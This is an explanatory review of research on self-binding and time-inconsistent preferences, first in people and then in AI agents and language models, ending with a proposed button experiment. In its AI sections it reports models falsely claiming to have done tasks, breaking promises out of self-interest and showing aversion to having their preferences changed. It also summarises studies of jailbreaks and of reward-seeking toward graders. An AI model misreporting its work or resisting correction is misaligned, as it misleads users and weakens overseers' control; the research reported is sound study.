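Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can detect time-inconsistency by asking people how much they would pay for an option as well as which one they prefer. They call this "pricing out". Suppose a week ahead, someone would pay $1 to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, she would pay $5 for the healthy snack if she felt gorged, which happens 20% of the time, and $1 for the unhealthy snack otherwise. On average, the healthy snack is worth 0.2 × $5 − 0.8 × $1 = $0.20 more to her on the day. A consistent person with accurate expectations would have offered $0.20 in advance, so something other than news about her appetite must explain the $1.

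This works only if an extra dollar is worth the same to her whether or not she has gorged herself, and if nothing she learns between the two choices changes how much she expects to need the money. Researchers also have to know how the value of money depends on the amount. These conditions are reasonable for small sums that she will pay or receive well after the experiment. They would fail for large sums if she might lose her job in the meantime. Carrera and colleagues' gym experiment comes close to meeting them, because it made modest payments after the four weeks had ended.

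Researchers can't distinguish a preference reversal from a mistaken forecast by pricing out alone. If the woman wrongly believed that she would feel gorged a third of the time, the healthy snack would be worth 1/3 × $5 − 2/3 × $1 = $1 to her in advance, even if her preferences never reversed. To rule out a mistaken forecast, researchers would also need to ask how she expected to feel.

### People who change their orders and still refuse to commit

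Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, ran a free food delivery service for 389 customers of grocery shops in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers did not know that they were in an experiment. They ordered a week ahead from a list of 20 foods, and when the food arrived, the delivery person unexpectedly offered to exchange up to four items. About 46% exchanged at least one, and the new selections had fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories. For later deliveries, customers could give up the option to exchange in advance, and 53% did.

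People who had changed their first order were less likely to commit than those who had kept to it (44% compared with 60%). If people bound themselves because they expected their preferences to reverse, the difference should have gone the other way. By these figures, about six in ten of those who committed had made no exchanges when they first had the chance. The researchers found the same pattern in both cities.

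Sadoff and colleagues suggest that the people with the biggest self-control problems were the least aware of them. But the pattern could arise without any naivety. Some customers may have changed their orders because their appetites or family plans varied from week to week, and they would have had good reason to keep the option of making exchanges. Customers who never wanted to change anything would lose nothing by committing. Strack and Taubinsky note that a customer's tendency to switch to unhealthier food was only weakly correlated from one occasion to another. They calculate that stable differences between people explain only 4% to 11% of the variation in switching.

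Charging a small fee for commitment would help separate these explanations. Customers who committed only because it was free should then stop committing. Carrera and colleagues cite an experiment by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger in which demand for commitment fell substantially once it had even a small price.

### Binding oneself when giving up is rare

In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, Studer, Koch and colleagues (2018) asked whether people bind themselves because they expect their willpower to fail. They tested 59 men, using pictures of women in lingerie or swimwear as rewards. A man could see a less attractive picture for no effort, or earn a more attractive one by squeezing a handgrip two, four or six times. After choosing the more attractive picture, he could give up at any point and take the other instead. On half the trials, he could remove the option of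 the less attractive picture before choosing. In a second task, he had to wait up to ten seconds for the more attractive picture instead of squeezing.

When the men could remove the easier option, they did so in 52% of squeezing trials and 49% of waiting trials. But when they were not offered the chance to remove it, they gave up after choosing the better picture in only 0.5% of squeezing trials and 1.7% of waiting trials. Being able to remove the easier option modestly raised their chance of getting the better picture, from 79% to 83% in the squeezing task and from 71% to 77% in the waiting task.

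Studer and colleagues compared two models of why the men did this. In one, people bind themselves when they expect their willpower to fail, so they should do it more often when the better picture takes more effort. In the other, an easy alternative makes a demanding task less appealing, and people remove the alternative to stay motivated. They should then bind themselves most when they clearly prefer the better picture. The motivation model fitted the data better, because the men bound themselves less often as the number of squeezes increased. This result is also hard to explain by self-control costs, because the easy picture should be harder to resist when the better one takes more effort.

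However, removing the easier picture was free. A man who was sure he wouldn't want it lost nothing by removing it, whether or not this helped his motivation, while a man who was less sure had a reason to keep it, and this would produce the same pattern. Eleven of the men in the squeezing task removed the easier picture every time and ten never did, so habit or a general tendency to say yes may have mattered too. The improvement in their results doesn't show why they removed the easier picture, because anyone who removes it can no longer choose it. In Toussaert's experiment, by contrast, people gave up money to remove a story they expected to resist, which makes indifference a less likely explanation.

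### Why refusing a device is weak evidence too

People with reversing preferences may refuse a commitment device because they are naive. Without any incentive, the gym members expected to visit 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the members' average β was 0.55, while the members believed it was 0.84. By that estimate, they recognised only about a third of their tendency to favour the present.

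Even someone who knows her β exactly may refuse a commitment device. Suppose a gym visit brings a member $8 worth of better health later, and the effort costs her between $0 and $10 on any given day, with every amount equally likely. She would like to go whenever the effort costs less than $8. If her β is 0.8, she will go only when it costs less than $6.40. She will skip a visit she wanted herself to make on 16% of days, but she will be right to stay at home on another 20%. The table shows how much an average day is worth to her, judged in advance, if she has to pay a penalty later whenever she skips.

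| Her β | No contract | $2 penalty | $9 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.20 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| 0.8 | $3.07 | $2.80 | $3.00 |
| 0.6 | $2.69 | $2.20 | $3.00 |

With a β of 0.8, she should refuse both contracts, and no other penalty would make her better off. A $9 penalty would get her to the gym every day, but she would lose more on the days when she should have stayed at home than she gained on the others. With a β of 0.6, she would want the $9 penalty but should refuse the $2 one, because she would often skip the gym anyway and have to pay. Carrera and colleagues prove that uncertainty can have this effect under much more general conditions. This could explain why information lowered demand in their experiment. A member who learns that her β is 0.6, not 0.8, has more reason to refuse a contract with a small penalty, because she expects to pay it more often.

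*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2020) describes a savings plan in the Philippines that let people with low incomes choose their own instalments and their own penalty for missing them. Of those who signed up, 55% defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they had chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan. People who seemed from their answers to be hyperbolic discounters, and to know it, were less likely to sign up and less likely to default. So some of the people with the clearest reason to want a commitment device turned this one down.

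Whether people refuse a contract may also depend on whose money they would lose. In Carrera and colleagues' review of earlier studies, take-up of penalty contracts averaged 22% when people risked their own money and 47% when the researchers provided it. These studies differed in many other ways, but people have no obvious reason to be more conflicted when someone else supplies the money. Someone who refuses one contract might accept another with a larger penalty or a more predictable task, so researchers would have to vary these terms before treating her refusal as a sign that she has no conflict.

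## What self-binding have AI agents shown?

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, predicts that some trained AI agents will bind themselves against parts of their own motivation. A shard is an influence on a learner's decisions that reinforcement creates and certain contexts activate. *Shard Theory*, an introductory essay, describes a baby who happens to get a lollipop into his mouth. The sugar triggers a reward signal, which strengthens the brain activity that came shortly before, such as whatever made him reach for a red disc. After enough lollipops, he reaches for one whenever he sees it. The theory is meant to apply to artificial neural networks that learn by reinforcement as well as to brains.

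A shard becomes active only in certain situations, so other shards can keep it inactive by avoiding those situations. The essay's example is a drinker who alternates between binges and carefully staying away from the bar. Most of the time, the shards behind his other goals are in control and steer him away from anything to do with alcohol. Once he sees a drink, the alcoholic shard activates and takes over. According to the theory, only large shards that can predict what the others will do should be able to plan this kind of avoidance, because simple shards are little more than habits.

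Shards resemble Ainslie's interests, which reinforcement also builds. But an interest gains strength as its reward gets closer, while a shard gains strength when something triggers it. Suppose the drinker's way home goes past a pub that is closed until evening. Under shard theory, he has a reason to take another street, because seeing the pub could trigger his alcoholic shard. His discount curve alone gives him no such reason. If the alcoholic shard is inactive when he chooses his route, he has only a conflict across time, but if he stands at the bar with both kinds of shard active, he has a conflict at one time.

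Shards may also steer an agent away from experiences that would strengthen a rival shard. In the essay, someone turns down a place at a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more egotistical, and people avoid heroin because they foresee what they would want afterwards. According to the essay, such behaviour is mysterious on the standard view of an agent with fixed goals. But Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, which has only one goal, would also turn down the law school if it expected going there to change that goal. The binge drinker is harder to explain with one consistent goal, though a hyperbolic discounter could behave the same way.

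The essay draws its evidence from familiar human behaviour like this and includes no experiments on AI agents. It acknowledges that the research is still to be done and that the attempt "is probably not going to pan out". It also says the theory does not explain well how people get better with age at learning from mistakes made long ago. Shard theory is therefore a reason to look for self-binding in AI agents, but not evidence that it happens.

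### Do language models discount hyperbolically?

Most research on time preferences in AI concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 paid 1 to 60 months later. For each delay, they estimated the delayed sum that a model would value as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000 for a two-year delay, for example, the model valued money two years away at half its face value.

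A hyperbola closely fitted the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. As model size increased, the hyperbolic fit improved and the exponential fit worsened. However, the researchers excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve, so this trend describes only the remaining models.

How much weight a hyperbolic discounter gives the future depends on how steeply it discounts. With k = 1 per month, a model would value money five years away at under 2% of its face value, while an exponential discounter with δ = 0.99 per month would value it at 55%. Hyperbolic discounting alone is therefore not enough to support Mazeika and colleagues' conclusion that larger models give considerable weight to the future.

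*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that choices about smaller sums, with later rewards of around $25, $55 or $85, were much less orderly. An ordinary discounter should be more willing to wait when the extra money is greater or the delay is shorter. Most of the models did not show this pattern, including several that reason at length before answering. The two studies differed in their sums, wording and models, so both results could be right. But if a model discounts smoothly in one questionnaire and erratically in another, we can't infer much from either about how it would behave elsewhere.

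The answers also depend on instructions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that encouraged a focus on the future with prompts that encouraged a focus on the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when given the future-focused prompts.

### Why a curve does not show a reversal

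Suppose a model's answers fit a hyperbolic discount curve with k = 0.1 per month. It should prefer $1,000 now to $1,080 in a month, because it values the $1,080 at only $982. If both payments were 24 months further away, it would value them at $294 and $309, so it should prefer to wait. The curve therefore predicts a preference reversal, but Mazeika and colleagues did not observe one. The earlier payment in their questions was always immediate, and no time passed between a model's answers.

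This matters because, as Halevy found with students, people whose answers on a single day suggest a reversal may still keep to their plan. Mazeika and colleagues also sampled each answer independently, so a model that chose to wait had no plan to abandon later. The money was hypothetical, so nothing the model did afterwards depended on its answer.

Answers to hypothetical questions may be a poor guide to behaviour. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave models 15 standard preference tests and had them play three multi-round games, including one about managing a shared resource. The test results did not consistently predict how the models played. The tests measured concern for other players, equality and the environment, so the finding may not apply to tests of patience.

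Their analysis also separates two reasons an agent might look impatient. It may value later rewards less, or it may fail to look beyond the next step. An agent that looks only one step ahead will take a small reward available now, but will be indifferent between two rewards that are both further off. If it looks further ahead only some of the time, its choices will become more impatient as a reward gets close, much like those of a hyperbolic discounter. Better planning would then remove the problem without changing how the agent values delay.

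Abels and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cook and colleagues that estimated discounting from how models searched for a job. This is closer to real behaviour than a questionnaire, because a searcher must keep deciding whether to wait for a better offer. The formulas for human discounting may also be wrong for AI agents. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which studies how a model represents time preferences internally, raises this possibility.

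### Stopping rules

An agent working on a long task could bind itself by setting a spending limit that it can't change later. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, studied something similar by having six language models gamble. In one game, the models started with $100 and played a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. Each bet lost 10% of the stake on average, so the best strategy was not to play.

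The researchers varied how LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, set its stake:

| Rule for the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Experimenters set it at $70 | 2% |
| Model chooses up to $70 once and keeps to it | 5% |
| Model chooses up to $70 every round | 85% |
| Model chooses up to $100 every round | 80% |

The model usually stopped after its first loss when the stake was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the stake. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, since a player who has lost $70 out of $100 can't stake another $70. In a separate comparison, Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, went bankrupt in 1% of games with fixed stakes and 15% of games with revisable stakes. Some of that gap arises because it placed a bet in only 21 of its 100 fixed-stake games.

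Even so, the experiment suggests that LLaMA-3.1-8B would have benefited from accepting a locked stake as a commitment device. It provides no evidence that the model would have bound itself, because the experimenters imposed the lock and the model could not choose or refuse it.

In another gambling task, some prompts asked the models to set their own profit target and decide when to stop. These prompts raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. The models also raised their targets during play in nearly half of these games, compared with 11–17% of games without the request. Because the model can raise its target at any time, the target removes no options and is closer to one of Ainslie's personal rules than to a commitment device. All six models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger models may keep to their targets better.

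### Leaving conversations

A model that ends a conversation gives up the option of saying more in it. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) describes an experiment that gave models three ways to leave: a tool they could use, a phrase they could write, and a question about whether they wanted to go. When they continued real conversations, they left between 0.28% and 32% of the time, depending on the model and the method. After allowing for false alarms, the researchers estimated a rate of 0.06% to 7% in actual use.

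Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, made models less likely to refuse a request but more likely to leave the conversation. We would expect this if models left to avoid giving in, as a recovering drinker might leave a party. But leaving may just have been another way to refuse. It also ends an exchange the model is already inclined to end, so it would make sense even if the model had no fear of changing its mind.

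Some commercial models can also leave conversations. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced this ability for extreme cases in which a user is persistently harmful or abusive. The company, not the models, devised the ability, mainly as part of its research into the possible welfare of AI systems.

### Rules, contracts and notes

AI agents have also made rules for groups that include themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents share a simulated fishery. They discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. A rule can penalise large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. Self-government raised the whole group's chance of surviving by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but this advantage disappeared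 when there were too few fish for everyone. During these shortages, the agents wrote rules that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but voted them down.

An agent that votes for a catch limit restricts four others along with itself. As with a constitution, we can't tell from the vote whether the agent was worried about its own future choices. The same problem arises in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), where researchers let self-interested agents negotiate contracts in a bargaining task. Like Schelling's house-buyer, an agent might accept such a contract only to influence the other party. The agents did poorly when their positions were unequal.

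An agent can also leave instructions for its later sessions. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) tested models on requests such as remembering a user's shellfish allergy for next time. In one version the models had a tool for saving notes, and in another they could schedule tasks. A saved note may influence what the model does in its next session, but it doesn't remove any of the model's options.

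Mazeika and colleagues asked models to evaluate futures in which their preferences had been reversed. Larger models were more averse to losing their strongest preferences, as goal-preservation theory suggests. But the models were only comparing descriptions, and the researchers found no sign that the models actively resisted such changes.

| Case | What it limits | Cost to the agent | Who initiated it |
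|---|---|---|---|
| Locked stake | Later changes to the stake | None for accepting it | Experimenters imposed it |
| Profit target | Nothing, if the model can raise it | None | The prompt asked for it |
| Leaving a conversation | Further replies | It can no longer help the user | Experimenters or the developer offered it |
| Fishery rules | Catches or membership | Possibly fewer fish | The experiment included voting |
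| Contract | Breaking the agreed terms | Whatever it would gain by breaking them | Researchers supplied the mechanism |
| Note for a later session | Nothing | The effort of saving it | The user asked for it |
| Aversion to changed preferences | Nothing | None | Researchers asked the question |

No AI agent in these cases gave something up, unprompted, to restrict its own later choices. But none of the studies looked for this behavior, so they are weak evidence that it doesn't happen. It could easily go unnoticed in the records of a long task, where an agent's self-imposed spending limit would look like ordinary good practice.

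### Why a promise is not self-binding

An agent that announces a limit may not have bound itself. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that abandoning it is impossible or costly. An agent that says it will spend no more than $50, and can spend $51 without consequence, has made a promise but not a commitment in this sense.

Tang and colleagues studied promises that an agent couldn't keep. A chatbot without a scheduler might promise to remind the user tomorrow, but it won't run again until the user writes to it. They gave four small models 293 requests that could prompt such promises. With no tools and no information about when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of responses. They promised something they couldn't do in 37.2% and falsely claimed to have already done it in 8.7%.

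GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, failed in only 4.4% of its responses. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted, or told the user how to arrange it. It also judged the responses, which may have made its own results look better, but the gap is large. Telling the small models that they could not act between messages reduced their failure rate to 25%, so many of their empty promises seem to have come from overlooking this limitation.

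Giving the models suitable tools did not completely solve the problem. With a tool for saving notes, the small models still falsely claimed to have saved something in 10.4% of responses. Models may also break promises they could keep. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shi and colleagues in which models broke public promises when it was in their interest. A researcher who counted promises as self-binding would therefore find many cases of it in models that had not restricted themselves at all.

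A model's earlier words can affect what it does later. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) asked models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's own answer to the first question, then measured how this changed its answer to the second. The inserted answer affected the second answer in all 22 models, although nobody had asked them to be consistent. For some pairs, a "Yes" to the first question made a "Yes" to the second less likely.

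This is a little like Ainslie's account of personal rules, in which today's choice sets a precedent for tomorrow's. But Ainslie's drinker refuses a drink partly because of what refusing will lead him to expect of himself. Armstrong's models did not choose their first answers, so they could not have chosen them for their effect on the second. The experiment does suggest a way for a model to influence its later behaviour, perhaps by writing early in a task that it never exceeds a budget. Such a statement would be a soft device at best, because the model could still exceed the budget.

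### Imitation, instructions and training

Suppose an agent with $200 to spend on a task asks its payment provider to block anything above $50. Nobody told it to do this, and the provider charges it $2 for the block. This would be better evidence of conflict than any of the cases above, but the agent might have had reasons other than conflict.

A model that binds itself might be imitating people, since language models learn from human writing, which contains a great deal of advice about budgets and resolutions. Imitation could also explain the discounting results. People tend to discount hyperbolically, so a model that imitates them well should too, and larger models may be better imitators. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models have more similar preferences because their training data overlaps. Mazyaki and colleagues quote a model that justified switching its choices by citing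 hyperbolic discounting in humans.

Lee and colleagues argue that imitation explains little of the difference between fixed and variable betting. Showing models an example of a gambler who kept raising the stakes increased bankruptcies in only one of six combinations of model and betting rule. This is good evidence that the models weren't just copying the example. It doesn't rule out that they had learned how gamblers behave from human writing, because they would have had that knowledge with or without the example.

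Instructions can have a similar effect without mentioning self-binding. Abels and colleagues told models to act as people with 24 different sets of priorities, and the models' choices in the games broadly reflected those priorities. If a user asks an agent to be careful with money, the agent may sensibly obey by setting itself a spending limit, even if it doesn't expect to be tempted to overspend.

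Training could also teach an agent to limit itself. If developers penalise overspending, an agent that often overspends might learn to prevent this by setting a limit first, much as Ainslie's pigeons learned to peck a key that removed a temptation. But if developers reward agents for looking careful, an agent that never overspends might also learn to set a limit, even though it doesn't need one.

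These explanations do not exclude conflict. An agent that had learned to spend like an impulsive person might really overspend whenever it had the money, and a limit could then help it as a locked account helps a saver. But agents without any conflict may set limits too. If 60% of agents with a conflict would pay the $2, and 40% of those without one would also pay because they had read that it was prudent, an agent with a conflict would be only 1.5 times as likely to pay as one without.

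## What test would separate the explanations in an AI agent?

In this proposed experiment, an AI agent works on a task for up to 130 steps. At step 100, a button appears that pays 10 credits and ends the run when pressed. If the agent hasn't pressed it by step 130, it gets 30 credits. These are the rewards from the earlier example, with ten steps for each day. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 per step would therefore prefer the 30 credits until step 95, then switch to preferring the 10.

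The experiment has three stages:

1. At step 0, the agent can pay 0.1 credits to delete the button. It knows that the deletion will fail at random in half the runs, and that it will pay only if the deletion works.
2. The experimenters ask another copy of the agent, in the same position, how likely it would be to press the button if it appeared.
3. If the deletion fails, the button appears at step 100. The experimenters record whether the agent presses it, and how well the agent does its other work while the button is there.

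The failed deletions serve the same purpose as Toussaert's random menus, which gave many people a choice they had asked to avoid. The agent pays nothing when a deletion fails, so it has the same reason to buy one as it would if deletions always worked.

Before running the test, the experimenters should check that the credits matter to the agent by confirming that it takes 30 over 10 when both are available immediately. They should also offer a deletion that does nothing, because people often accept commitment devices by mistake. If the agent buys this deletion about as often as the real one, its purchases are not evidence of self-binding.

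### Changing one condition at a time

The experimenters can vary when they offer the deletion. The hyperbolic discounter would pay most at about step 70 and nothing after step 95, because by then it wants to press the button. Kurth-Nelson and Redish predict that timing will matter much more to a steep discounter than to a patient one. A committee of exponential discounters could show the same pattern, so varying the timing cannot distinguish a committee from a single evaluator. But an agent that still pays at step 97 and then leaves the button alone does not fit this kind of preference reversal.

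They can also add a cue that might trigger a drive without changing the rewards. A countdown that leads to nothing might encourage the agent to finish quickly, and a checklist that nobody will mark might encourage it to be thorough. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives some reason to expect such cues to have an effect. A language model moving around a grid reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, but useless goal-like objects also influenced it. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

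A cue can also give the agent information. An agent that sees a countdown may reasonably infer that its user is in a hurry, so the experimenters should tell it that they chose the cue at random. They should then check that the cue hasn't changed the rewards it expects.

To test for a strategic reason, the experimenters can add a partner that shares useful data only with agents it expects to stay until step 130. In some runs the partner can see whether the agent has deleted the button, and in others it can't. If the agent binds itself to influence the partner, it should delete the button only when the partner can see that it has. If it is guarding against accidental presses instead, it should leave the button in place when pressing it requires confirmation.

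Finally, the test can let the agent choose what to delete. It can remove either the button or the last thirty steps, which commits it to the 10 credits. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| What the experimenters change or record | One evaluator whose preferences reverse | Drives active at the same time | One consistent goal and an outside reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast by an agent that pays | It will press the button | It may expect to wait | Depends on the reason |
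| Choice when the deletion fails | Presses the button | Often waits, perhaps working less well | Does whatever then serves its goal |
| Later offer | Pays most around step 70 and nothing after step 95 | May still pay after step 95 | Pays whenever the reason applies |
| Irrelevant cue | No effect | Strengthens one of the drives | No effect |
| Partner cannot see the deletion | No effect | No effect | Stops paying, if the partner was the reason |
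| Choice of what to delete | Deletes only the button | Each drive deletes the other's option when its own cue is present | Deletes whichever option the outside reason makes harmful |

If the agent deleted the button when it saw the checklist, and deleted the last thirty steps when it saw the countdown, its behavior would be hard to explain by a discount curve alone. The hyperbolic discounter never needs to protect its wish for the 10 credits, because once it has that wish, it keeps it until it presses the button. Deletion in both directions would suggest two drives, each restraining the other.

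But the two drives might take turns, like Schelling's warm boy and cold boy, so the experimenters would need to show both cues together. If the agent then gives something up to delete the button even though it expects to resist it, and does resist it but makes more mistakes in its work, two drives are probably active at once. The mistakes alone would not be enough, since the button might just be distracting.

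Testing conditions like these is more useful than comparing how well two theories fit one set of choices. In Studer and colleagues' waiting task, the willpower and motivation models fit the men's choices between the two pictures equally well, and the motivation model ranked higher because it was simpler.

### How much would a result show?

Suppose 60% of agents with simultaneous drives would pay to delete the button, and 50% of agents whose preferences reverse would too. These figures and the others in the table below are invented. Payment is then only 1.2 times as likely under simultaneous drives, so it hardly favours either explanation.

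The forecast and the failed deletion add much more evidence. An agent whose preferences reverse should pay because it expects to press the button, so few such agents would pay, forecast that they would wait, and then wait when the deletion failed. If 3% of them would do all three, compared with 30% of agents with simultaneous drives, the result is ten times as probable under simultaneous drives.

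| Result | Probability with simultaneous drives | Probability under the rival explanation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Agent pays and correctly forecasts that it will wait | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 |
| The same, if the rival explanation allows random giving-in | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2 |

The last row resembles the case of Dekel and Lipman's diner, who has no conflict at noon but sometimes wants the hamburger more. A similar agent might press the button in one run out of ten and wait in the rest. It could pay a small price as insurance and still correctly forecast that it would probably wait. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability of simultaneous drives to 91%, but the ratio of 2 would raise it only to 67%.

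A higher price would help rule out insurance. At step 0, the hyperbolic discounter values waiting at 1.23 credits more than pressing the button. For any agent with that valuation, insurance is worth 0.1 credits if the chance of pressing is above about 8%, but it is worth 0.8 credits only if the chance is above 65%. An agent that pays 0.8 credits and waits in nearly every run is not insuring itself against lapses, unless its forecast is badly wrong. Many agents with simultaneous drives would also refuse to pay 0.8 credits, so the experimenters should try several prices.

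### Copies and resets

AI agents make this kind of experiment much easier. The experimenters can save an agent's state at step 0, start a thousand runs from it, and change only the cue or the price. They can see what the same agent does with and without the button, which is impossible with a person. No copy remembers an earlier run, so it can't learn from those runs what the experimenters are looking for or try to be consistent with its earlier answers.

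Using copies also keeps an agent from acting to match its own forecast, because one copy can make the forecast and another can be given the choice to press the button.

A thousand runs would yield a far more precise estimate of the rate of giving in than Toussaert could get from 27 people. But they would all be runs of one agent, so they would be weak evidence about other models, or even about the same model after more training.

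### Testing the test on agents with known motives

Before using the experiment on an agent whose motives are unknown, researchers should try it on agents they have built to have a particular conflict, or none. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on their method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which studied whether models do what users and developers want or what they believe will be rewarded by a grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership.

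The researchers' original measure failed. They trained models on invented documents describing what one authority preferred, then looked for a change in behaviour, but the change was about the same whichever authority the documents described. For example, the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was trained on documents stating that EU law required a certain coding style, and it inferred that the leadership must want that style too. The researchers then gave two copies of each model opposite beliefs about two authorities that disagreed. When tested on a set of short programming tasks, this version correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The researchers might not have found the fault in the original measure without models whose aims they already knew.

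An agent known to discount hyperbolically is an obvious candidate for the button experiment. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built one using ordinary reinforcement-learning methods. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, object that such an agent also needs a policy that accounts for elapsed time. Their own agent has such a policy and is time-consistent, unlike Fedus and colleagues' agent. Researchers could use this difference by training two agents with the same discount function, one that keeps to its original plan and one that reconsiders at every step. Only the agent that reconsiders should show a conflict in the experiment.

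Hyperbolic discounting does not guarantee a reversal in a particular task. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes a simulated planning agent that could collect a small reward immediately or leave to get a delayed one. With hyperbolic discounting, the agent behaved inconsistently at only one of the settings tested. At that setting, it always planned to take the small reward once more and then leave, so it never left. Researchers running the test would therefore have to confirm that their agent abandons its plan when it reaches step 100.

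The test would also need a sophisticated agent, since a naive one doesn't expect to change its plans and so has no reason to give anything up to bind itself. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows its discount function will make it change its plans.

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares two simulated agents with several drives. Each agent moved around a grid to keep four internal needs, which we can think of as food, water and so on, close to a target level. One agent had a single network that learned from a combined reward. The other had four networks, each trained on the reward for one need, and it chose the action with the highest total value across the four. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

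The agent with four networks might never bind itself, even though it has several drives by design, so a failure to bind would not be evidence that an agent has only one drive. These networks used standard Q-learning, in which a learner values each situation as though it would choose every later action itself. The food network would therefore assign no value to restraining the water network, because its estimates don't account for what the water network will do. To correct this, researchers would have to train each network on what the whole agent actually does next.

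### Temporal preference inside a language model

Researchers can also look inside an AI agent and change what they find. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* describes an attempt to find where Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, represents its preference between short-term and long-term options. Each of the model's 36 layers passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next.

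The researchers used several methods, which pointed to layers 17 to 35. They trained simple classifiers to tell from the activations whether a text expressed a short-term or long-term choice, and at layer 26 these were right 99.2% of the time. They also used activation patching, in which they ran the model on one prompt, replaced one component's output with its output from another prompt, and checked whether the model's choice changed.

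They then changed the model's preference by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations as the model runs, here calculated from the average difference between long-term and short-term choices. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, where it made the long-term answer up to about 3.4 times as likely relative to the short-term one. It was less effective at layer 26, where the preference was easiest to detect.

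The effect was spread over many components, and even the most important one accounted for less than about 1% of the total in one analysis, so the mechanism does not look like a separate part of the model devoted to patience. The same layers also contained information about whether a chain of reasoning had gone wrong.

The model's choices were also unstable. In one test, it chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the instructions set a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could meet it, but the model still chose the larger sum about half the time. It mostly chose whichever option was listed first. An agent like this would fail the button experiment's opening checks, regardless of its activations.

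Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, got larger effects in a bigger model, Qwen3-32B. They had it choose between one sum now and another later. Averaged over delays from an hour to ten years, the later payment had to be about 2.7 times the immediate one for the model to choose it without steering. Strong steering towards the short term raised this ratio to 8.3, and strong steering towards the long term lowered it to 1.1. Steering of the same strength in a random direction had smaller and less consistent effects. They warn that the steering may have changed more than patience, since long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and less urgent.

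Steering could provide another known case for checking the button experiment. Researchers could steer a language model towards the long term until step 95 and towards the short term afterwards, giving it a preference reversal that they controlled. They could show the model records of what its steered copies had done, so that it could foresee the change. If the model then paid to delete the button, the experiment should indicate preference reversal. The experiment would need fixing if it indicated simultaneous drives instead.

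### What internal evidence would count as separate drives?

A direction that makes a model more or less patient could change the balance between a patient drive and an impatient one, or it could adjust a single discount rate. Evidence of two drives would need to show that researchers can weaken one preference without directly changing the strength of the other, and that both are active when the model chooses, including the one that loses.

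In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) looked for something similar in reward models, which score other models' answers during training. They trained some reward models to prefer helpful answers, some to prefer harmless ones, and some to do both. They then identified the neurons most active for each aim and switched them off.

In the models trained only on harmlessness, this reduced accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 percentage points and slightly improved accuracy on helpfulness tests. In the models trained only on helpfulness, it reduced accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and improved accuracy on harmlessness tests. But nearly half of the neurons associated with one aim were also associated with the other. When Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these shared neurons from the single-aim models into the models trained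 on both aims, activity from the two kinds of single-aim model moved the scores in opposite directions. So the aims conflicted, but the researchers could not assign each aim its own set of neurons. A reward model also has no later choices to restrict, because it only scores answers.

Suppose researchers running the button experiment found some neurons that made the agent thorough and others that made it want to finish quickly. Switching off the "thorough" neurons at step 0 should stop the agent from paying for the deletion. Switching off the "quick" neurons at step 100 should make waiting easier, so any drop in the quality of its work should disappear. These results would connect the internal conflict to self-binding, which neither the steering studies nor the reward models do.

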